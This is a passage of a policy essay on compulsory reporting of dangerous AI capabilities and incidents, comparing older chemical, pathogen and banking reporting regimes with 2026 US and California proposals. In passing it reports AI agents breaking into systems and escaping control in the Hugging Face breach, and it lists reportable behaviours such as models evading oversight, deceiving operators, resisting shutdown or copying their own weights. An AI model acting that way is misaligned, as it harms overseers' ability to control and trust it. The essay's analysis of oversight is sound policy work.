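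In 2022, Boston University scientists combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice, compared with 100% for the early strain alone. An NIH official said the agency should have heard about the experiment beforehand. The university said it had no duty to tell NIH because it had paid for the work itself and had local safety approval.

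In both cases the two sides disagreed about whether the trigger applied, much as lawyers now disagree about OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach. Neither NIH nor the researchers had much reason to read an ambiguous rule strictly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace this policy's successor and to strengthen independent oversight.

### Laboratories that need a licence

Under the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories need government approval to possess any of the pathogens and toxins on an official list. The FBI checks laboratory staff, and federal inspectors visit before work starts, at each three-year registration renewal, and sometimes without warning. The programme covers research from the beginning and applies to private laboratories as well as those with federal funding.

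Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) report in *Catching bugs*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that by 2016 the programme had suspended or revoked the registrations of about 10 laboratories, when about 300 were registered. By late 2021 it had also prevented about 10 experiments in a category that requires special approval. They conclude that the programme has probably reduced risk, because some laboratories would otherwise have continued unsafe work. Their evidence includes interviews with three former programme officials, but no measure of how many accidents the programme prevented.

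An inspector can check whether a freezer contains anthrax, but under the 2017 policy, people had to predict what an experiment would create, so the 10 suspensions and three referrals are not enough to conclude that inspection is simply better. Anderson-Samways and Acharya point out that the select agent list, by contrast, covers pathogens already known to be dangerous but misses those that scientists could engineer, which may pose the greatest risk.

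They prefer Canada's system, which has a similar list but also requires a licence for potentially dangerous research on new, engineered pathogens. To get one, a laboratory must assess the risks itself and plan how to control them, but it can't avoid the regulator by deciding that its project is harmless. Officials could similarly use thresholds based on computing power to identify which AI developers to examine before anyone agrees on how dangerous their models are.

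### When companies report too much

Banks show what can happen when a duty to report is broad and almost all the penalties are for failing to report. US banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a customer is laundering money or committing certain other crimes. They risk large fines if they miss a case, and the law protects them from being sued by customers they report. Filing an unnecessary report takes little more than staff time. In the 2023 fiscal year, banks and other financial companies filed about 4.6 million reports.

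The economist Előd Takáts called this problem "crying wolf" in a 2011 paper. In his model, banks know more than the government about which transactions look suspicious, and the government uses their reports to decide what to investigate. If the fine for missing a criminal is too high, banks report transactions that they consider only slightly suspicious. In the extreme case they report everything, and the government can't tell which customers worry them. Takáts found that US experience fitted the model. He suggested lowering fines, or even charging banks a small fee for each report.

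The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports in 2017. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. That figure probably understates the reports' value, because investigators can search the government's database without contacting the bank, and a report may help with a case years later. Still, nobody could read millions of reports closely enough to notice the few that need an immediate response.

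Whether AI reporting would reach such volumes depends mainly on what developers must report. Anthropic had to search more than 140,000 test runs to find its three intrusions. A law that penalised developers for leaving any unusual behaviour unreported could lead them to send thousands of automated alerts, among which regulators would have to find the three important ones. A duty limited to completed evaluations of serious biological or hacking abilities would produce far fewer reports.

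### How far the comparisons apply to AI

Gailmard and colleagues drew on 21 studies of US reporting systems and compared the design of 11 systems, most of them in health, transport and cybersecurity. They recommend requiring AI developers to report a narrow set of severe events at first, while letting users and other companies report lesser problems voluntarily. A safe harbour would protect those who report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent. Legislators or agencies would revise the list of reportable events as they learned more. Existing agencies would handle reports in their own fields; the Food and Drug Administration, for example, would handle those about medical devices.

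The argument for starting with narrow rules is that broad or vague ones overwhelm agencies and discourage companies from taking part. Banks' experience supports this, but rules can also be too narrow. State officials in California did not think SB 53 covered the Hugging Face breach. A duty can be narrow in subject and still apply early. Section 8(e) covers only substantial risks but requires a report before anyone has proved them.

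Gailmard and colleagues also want an actual event to trigger each report, which leaves companies less discretion than asking them to assess their own risks. But an event trigger would miss most capability findings. In one of their own examples, Dario Amodei had warned publicly about biological risks from AI while the internal studies behind his warning remained unpublished. Anthropic would not have had to submit those studies under their system, because no harmful event had occurred.

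The older designs would work differently for frontier AI because there are so few developers. NASA can hide a pilot among hundreds of thousands of others, but officials could often guess which frontier developer had sent an anonymous report about an unusually capable model. With so few reports, analysts would also have trouble finding patterns. Gailmard and colleagues warn that analysts can learn little about how common a problem is, even from a large collection of reports, unless they know how much people use each model. But a small agency could read every report and question the developers' staff, which no agency could do with millions of bank reports.

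AI also changes faster than chemicals or most known pathogens. An overdue toxicity study can still be useful after ten years, because the chemical's toxicity has not changed. A finding about an AI model may be of little use after six months if several competitors have released stronger models. An amnesty for old findings would therefore give officials less useful information than EPA's did in the 1990s, and a 30-day deadline could be too slow for some results. Guidance also goes out of date. EPA admits it has not updated its main documents on section 8(e) for more than 20 years, and the chemical company 3M has complained that parts of them are confusing.

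The hardest difference to overcome is the lack of an agreed way to measure a model's danger. Toxicologists have standard animal studies and accepted ways of deciding whether an increase in tumours is significant. AI developers set different thresholds even when they use the same virology questions. EPA partly avoided arguments over how to judge results by listing those that companies should report without weighing them against other evidence. An AI regulator could make a similar list, including results such as any trial in which novices did significantly better with a model than without it. It would have to revise the list often, and a developer that disliked the list could avoid it by choosing a different test.

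## Proposals of 2026 for a duty to notify

A bill in the US House of Representatives would create such a list for AI and give developers a week to report anything on it. It is one of several 2026 proposals to give officials earlier warning. None had become law by early December.

### Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on June 25, about two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A developer would have to send Commerce a report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that "reportable activity" had occurred. Despite the bill's title, that term covers capabilities as well as incidents:

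- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or get access it is not supposed to have
- theft of a model's weights, a credible attempt at theft, or a model's own attempt to copy them out
- capabilities that could materially help someone attack important software or infrastructure
- evidence that a model, without prompting, can greatly speed up AI research in ways that could seriously affect security
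- capabilities that could materially help people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that would otherwise be beyond them
- a near miss that only luck kept from becoming one of these events
- anything else the commerce secretary adds by regulation

In the earlier hypothetical, where the novice trial ends on February 1, Commerce would hear of the results by February 8, 113 days before the planned release. The company could send an incomplete report and add to it later. But to be reportable, the model's help must come "at a scale, speed, or level of sophistication" that could pose serious risks, and a company could argue that 12 novices succeeding with harmless stand-ins does not meet this threshold. The "reasonably believes" standard limits this argument, because officials could ask what a sensible developer would have concluded from the same results.

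The bill's exclusion for behaviour that testers provoke on purpose covers only some attempts to escape human control. Developers would still have to report a capability that appears only in a test. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach too, because its researchers were trying to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an escape.

The near-miss clause applies only when something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm, for example when a user obtained dangerous instructions but lacked the skill to follow them. It would not apply if the developer's monitoring stopped an agent in time, although the agent's attempt might be reportable under the first item on the list.

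The bill does not require developers to test their models. Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models and developers the duty covers, giving particular weight to whether a model has the listed capabilities. This is somewhat circular, because officials would need to know what a model can do before they could require its developer to tell them. They could avoid this problem by using computing power as a first filter, which the bill allows.

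The maximum penalty is $2 million for each day a violation continues. In the earlier example, where reporting costs a developer $100 million and concealment has a 20% chance of being discovered, the maximum fine would take 200 days to grow large enough to make reporting worthwhile. Commerce could impose less, and if the finding came out within a month, the fine would be far too small. Daily fines also discourage late reporting, because a developer that had hidden a finding for a year could owe up to $730 million, and Commerce could use the late report as proof of the delay. The bill requires the secretary to consider good-faith efforts to comply, but it doesn't offer fixed penalties like those that persuaded chemical companies to search their old files.

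Commerce would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of any report describing an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. This would make it harder for the department to ignore an alarming report. But a finding about an unreleased model's biological capabilities might not count as imminent. In that case, the bill's literal text sets no deadline for telling Congress until the developer sends a supplement, after which Commerce has 30 days.

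Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, praised the bill for letting the government see dangerous capabilities without dictating how companies innovate, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed no amendments in July. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

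### What officials could do with a report

Moran's bill would give companies much stronger protection than the relief that the Super Intelligence Force recommended in November. Nobody could use a report, or material the developer created solely to prepare it, as evidence against that developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

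The protection does not cover the underlying event. A plaintiff who obtained the original test logs independently could still sue over what they showed. California's attorney general could do the same. But if the state first learned of an incident from a federal report, its lawyers might have to prove that their evidence came from another source. A company that expected legal trouble would therefore have good reason to report quickly and fully.

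It is much less clear whether officials could restrict the model. The bill forbids them to use a report to "regulate" the developer, but says these limits do not prevent an agency from using the information to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The Commerce Department gave national security as its reason for the export controls on Fable. It could plausibly impose controls for the same reason based on a company's own report, and the company could plausibly reply that export controls are regulation. A court would have to decide, probably after the model had been off the market for some time.

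### Other bills in Congress

Moran also joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act, which they announced two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require incident reports and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). It would apply to systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reported that ignoring a shutdown order could cost a company $20 million a day.

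If Congress passed both bills, a developer that reported a dangerous capability to Commerce would have to consider that Homeland Security might respond by shutting the model down. The exception for preventing risks in Moran's first bill would probably permit this. Early warnings and emergency powers are compatible goals, but each bill changes the incentives under the other.

Two broader House proposals would create general rules for frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) followed in July. It cuts the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days in the earlier proposal to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an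 analysis on LessWrong. Three of its four reporting triggers require no harm, which is a large improvement on California's definition. But removing the harm requirement does not by itself make a worrying test result reportable, because the rule can still require an incident, even a harmless one such as an agent briefly escaping control.

The FRONTIER Act would also create a public register of large frontier developers and require them to disclose their ultimate owners, so officials would at least know which companies to ask for information.

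Senate negotiators have focused on letting officials check developers' work for themselves. In September, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test their products. They were also considering a role for the federal courts if the government wanted to block a release. Reuters reported these details in a story that Ya Libnan published as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), but could not establish what precautions would count as reasonable. President Trump said existing powers were already adequate, which suggested that he would not sign such a bill.

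Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on October 7 that comes closer to a duty to report findings. Developers would have to disclose "material safety and security risks" and report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and the framework says federal standards should address dangers including chemical and biological threats. But its list of reportable incidents covers hacking capabilities, failed safeguards and loss of control over agents, so developers would have to disclose a biological finding only if it counted as a material risk, a term that legislators would still need to define. Senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI bill.

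An older Senate bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* expected both civil liberties groups and industry to question the choice of an energy agency. Because officials would run the tests themselves, they would not depend on companies to volunteer findings. But they would learn only about the capabilities they thought to test for, and models that companies never released would need separate rules.

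### California's response to the breach

Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* on September 18, 2026. It gave California's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, in consultation with Cal OES and outside experts. The agency had to consider placing independent evaluators inside large developers, having them verify the companies' safety reports, requiring a way to shut models down, and widening the definition of a critical safety incident. GovAI reported that state officials had concluded the existing definition did not cover the Hugging Face breach.

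The order's preamble mentions both apparent attempts to use AI to create biological weapons and the agents' break-ins, but its instruction on reporting covers only "loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently disclosed. An agency could therefore follow the instruction without requiring developers to report biological test results.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, responded to the order with *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*. Its first priority is to replace triggers that depend on harm or difficult judgements with observable events. A developer would have to report when someone gained unauthorised access to unreleased weights, when a model got around its developer's controls or carried out a cyberattack by itself, or when critical infrastructure was damaged or disrupted. Nobody would first have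 to decide whether the event showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", the phrase in SB 53 that caused much trouble after the Hugging Face breach.

Tying the duty to report to observable triggers could give companies a reason to monitor very little. The institute therefore adds a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. After a breach like the one at Hugging Face, officials could ask whether the developer had monitored its systems well enough, as well as whether it had reported on time.

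A company that qualified as a frontier developer would also have to report incidents involving any of its broadly capable models, even one still in training. SB 53 currently covers incidents only if they involve a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Public information does not show whether the unreleased OpenAI model mainly responsible for the breach exceeded that figure. The institute expects more efficient training to produce models below the threshold that are more capable than the current best.

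None of these triggers would apply to a test of a model's biological capabilities in which nothing went wrong. The institute therefore proposes replacing SB 53's summaries on internal use with quarterly risk reports. Each report would cover every category of catastrophic risk, including risks from internal deployment and from model versions available only to selected users. Developers would also have to disclose any "determination" that a model already has, or will probably gain, the ability to contribute to a catastrophe. If a risk rose substantially above the level last reported, the developer would have 24 hours to tell Cal OES.

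In the hypothetical trial, officials could therefore hear on February 2, earlier than under any of the other proposals. But both "substantially" and "determination" are matters of judgement. A company could call its trial preliminary and postpone any determination until after more tests. The institute observes that developers can limit what they reveal under the present law by assessing internal risks less thoroughly. Having to report on biological risk every three months would make that harder to hide, since a report with no test results would invite questions. A minimum standard for the tests would prevent weak assessments more reliably.

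The amendments would let Cal OES compel records and testimony, direct a developer to answer particular questions, and examine the systems involved with help from outside experts. Developers would have to keep evidence of an incident for five years. Cal OES could also add kinds of reportable incident by regulation, send confidential warnings to other developers with the same weakness, and share reports with federal agencies and other states that protect them equally well.

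*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the governor's office, describes California's recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Licensed evaluators would send regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Regulators could thus learn of a biological capability from the evaluator, including details that a company might remove from a published report.

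The table compares Moran's bill with the institute's amendments and the state's recommendations.

| | Moran's bill | Institute for Law & AI's amendments | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Listed capabilities, control failures, theft of weights and some near misses | Observable incidents, near misses and rises in risk | A wider range of safety incidents |
| Deadline | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or under way | 24 hours for a substantial rise in risk; quarterly risk reports; no new deadline for incidents | 48 hours for critical safety incidents |
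| Recipient | Commerce Department, which informs Congress | Cal OES | State regulators |
| Required testing | None | None, but developers must have procedures to detect incidents | Independent testing at every stage |
| Protection for the reporter | Strict limits on using a report against the developer | Confidentiality when officials share reports | Whistleblower protection extended to contractors and former employees |
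| Power to investigate | Subpoenas to check compliance with the reporting duty | Records, testimony and examination of systems | Evaluators' access to models; a Cal OES investigation after any shutdown |
| What the government may do next | Respond to a security risk, but not regulate or punish on the basis of a report | Investigate, warn other developers and publish findings | Order an emergency shutdown or limit AI that designs its own successors |

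The state's recommendations are not binding. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Clearinghouses and duties for evaluators

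Earlier designs dealt more with who needs a warning. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien and colleagues proposed a clearinghouse that would receive evidence of dangerous capabilities and pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act on them. Anyone who found such a capability could report it, through compulsory or voluntary channels. Security researchers similarly report software flaws privately so that someone can fix them before attackers find out.

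For a biological finding, the defenders might include public health agencies, vaccine researchers and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. They might need to know which kind of pathogen to prepare for, but not exactly how the model helped. President Trump's June order created a clearinghouse for software flaws, but nothing similar for biology.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, also proposed a voluntary federal reporting hub in 2024. It would have accepted reports of harms and of hazards, including chemical and biological capabilities. Outside researchers could send warnings to a voluntary hub, but a developer with a damaging result would not have to report it.

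Anthropic's draft bill would require registered evaluators to alert the Commerce Department within 72 hours, a duty that present laws do not impose on them. Reporting would then depend less on whether the company wanted to report and more on which models evaluators could see and how freely they could test them. Evaluators who need the company's goodwill may be cautious about pressing for either.

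Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a wider system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. It would combine compulsory risk assessments with outside testing and evaluators based inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would make a warning more useful, because officials would have time to examine a model before it helped build its successor. A duty to notify can work without such powers, but officials would then have to rely on persuasion or laws written for other purposes.

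### Objections to a compulsory duty

Companies can reasonably complain that they won't know what to report. Moran's bill doesn't define "materially" or "serious risks", yet it allows fines of $2 million a day. Nervous companies might send Commerce every odd thing an agent did, since the first item on the list covers any behaviour suggesting an attempt to get around safeguards. Banks responded to similarly broad duties and large fines by filing millions of reports. A duty based on the institute's observable events would be easier to apply, but tests of biological ability produce nothing equivalent to an agent breaking into a server. For biological ability, regulators could require companies to report all results from specified tests and let officials decide which are alarming.

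The institute also wants developers to report near misses and anything else they consider material to public safety. Relying on the developer's own judgement avoids penalising a company for failing to guess what officials would find important. It also lets a company escape the duty if it sincerely considers a risk immaterial, so the clause can supplement the fixed triggers but can't replace them.

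Security is a harder problem because Moran's bill would require a "detailed description" and any known safeguard failures, which in some cases would be close to instructions for misuse. The bill exempts reports from public-records laws and orders Commerce to write procedures for protecting them. But the department could share them with other agencies, and urgent ones would also go to ten offices in Congress. Regulations could limit biological reports to the test's design, its results and the company's response, and cleared officials could read anything more dangerous at the company. The bill would allow this because it requires Commerce to define the categories of information that companies must submit.

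Some companies might argue that forced reporting violates the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought the law compelled companies to reveal their opinions on contentious subjects. A confidential report that 12 of 30 novices succeeded with a model is much closer to the factual safety reports that chemical companies have filed for decades. A duty to publish a company's views about catastrophic risk would be more vulnerable to a challenge. Legislators can reduce the legal risk by asking for test results and descriptions of events, and by keeping the reports confidential.

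David Sacks, the White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable when a developer drafts legislation for its own industry. Moran's bill also requires Commerce to consult developers, where appropriate, about the thresholds that decide who must report. A duty only to report gives large companies less room to exclude rivals than a licence would, particularly if small developers are exempt. Required testing costs more and creates a second opportunity for capture, because evaluators may depend on the companies they assess.

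Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the state's advisers suggested having officials assign evaluators instead of letting companies choose them, and revoking the licences of evaluators that lost their independence. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether the audit industry remained independent. These measures seem more useful than excluding developers from the discussion altogether, since developers know more than anyone else about how the tests work.

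An agency without enough experts could receive a good report and do nothing. Moran's bill would give Commerce new duties and subpoena powers but authorises no extra money, and CAISI was already short of money. A narrow duty would produce few enough reports for a small team to read, but the team would need someone who understands virology and someone who knows whom to call. This is a reason to fund the agency before the duty begins, rather than leave companies to decide when officials need to know.

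### Developers outside the United States

A US reporting law would be hard to enforce against a foreign company that published its weights online and did no business in the United States. Moran's bill defines a covered developer as any person or entity that trains a covered model, and it allows investigations abroad where the law permits, but a Chinese developer could still ignore a subpoena. The bill would apply to an American company that downloaded a foreign model and modified it enough to cross the Commerce Department's threshold.

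American developers may object that they would face a burden their foreign competitors avoid. The paperwork is unlikely to slow them much, but restrictions after a report could. However, if foreign models are only months behind, a report on an American model gives officials a few months to prepare for similar capabilities in models they can't control. This makes an early deadline more important, because officials would lose much of that time if the report arrived on the day of the American release.

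Governments could also share findings. The Institute for Law & AI proposes letting California pass reports to federal agencies and other states, and Bastians and Herbosch note that the EU rules already permit exchanges with American regulators. OpenAI has called for common global standards for incident reporting. Cantwell wants an emergency channel with China, modelled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments could use it to warn each other about a model that had escaped control, but they would be reluctant to disclose exactly how their best models could help build weapons.

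### The fear that a report will lead to a ban

Anthropic's experience with Fable gives developers reason to worry about how officials will respond to bad news. Protection from lawsuits does not remove that worry, because a company may care far more about losing several months of sales than about a fine. No sensible government could promise to leave a model on the market regardless of what its developer reported.

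Officials could instead promise a fair procedure. California's recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that dealt with the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed. A developer could challenge the order in court, but would have to obey it in the meantime. This procedure would give officials considerable power, but a developer deciding whether to report would have less to fear from it than from a repeat of what happened to Anthropic in June.

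Bastians and Herbosch suggest a milder form of reassurance for Europe. Without new legislation, the AI Office could announce that it will treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring them instead of imposing sanctions. But this promise would only be guidance, so a company with a serious finding would have to trust officials to keep it. Evidence from environmental regulation suggests that discretionary leniency mostly prompts companies to report minor violations.

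### Whether one agency should receive reports and punish companies

Under Moran's bill, reports would go to the commerce secretary, the official who ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable. The secretary would also decide which developers the duty covers and fine those that reported late. Companies would deal with one agency that had technical staff and could act quickly, but they might reasonably wonder whether anything they told CAISI's scientists would also reach the officials who control exports.

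*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from older industries and treats whether reports go to a regulator or a non-regulatory body as one of the main design choices. NASA's role in aviation is the obvious model for a separate recipient, but NASA could usually remove a pilot's name and take its time studying the report. If a developer reports that its next model could help someone make a virus, officials need to know which model it is, and they may need to act quickly.

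Separating the office that receives reports from prosecutors would therefore be more useful than separating it from every agency with power over AI. A technical office could receive the report, question the developer and alert the agencies that prepare for outbreaks, while the law kept the report itself from lawyers seeking fines for the underlying failure. If the model required restrictions, the office could send its assessment to a different official, who would have to justify any restrictions under a published standard. Companies that concealed a finding would still face penalties, which are needed to enforce the duty.

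California already partly separates reporting from enforcement, since Cal OES receives incident reports but only the attorney general can seek fines. However, both offices may pass reports to other parts of government, and the institute's amendments would also make Cal OES an investigator. Investigators need candid answers to establish what happened, but those answers might help a later prosecution. The institute's amendments include no equivalent to Moran's restrictions on using reports as evidence. Combining the proposed investigative powers with a narrower version of those restrictions would let Cal OES ask difficult questions without making every answer potential evidence in court.
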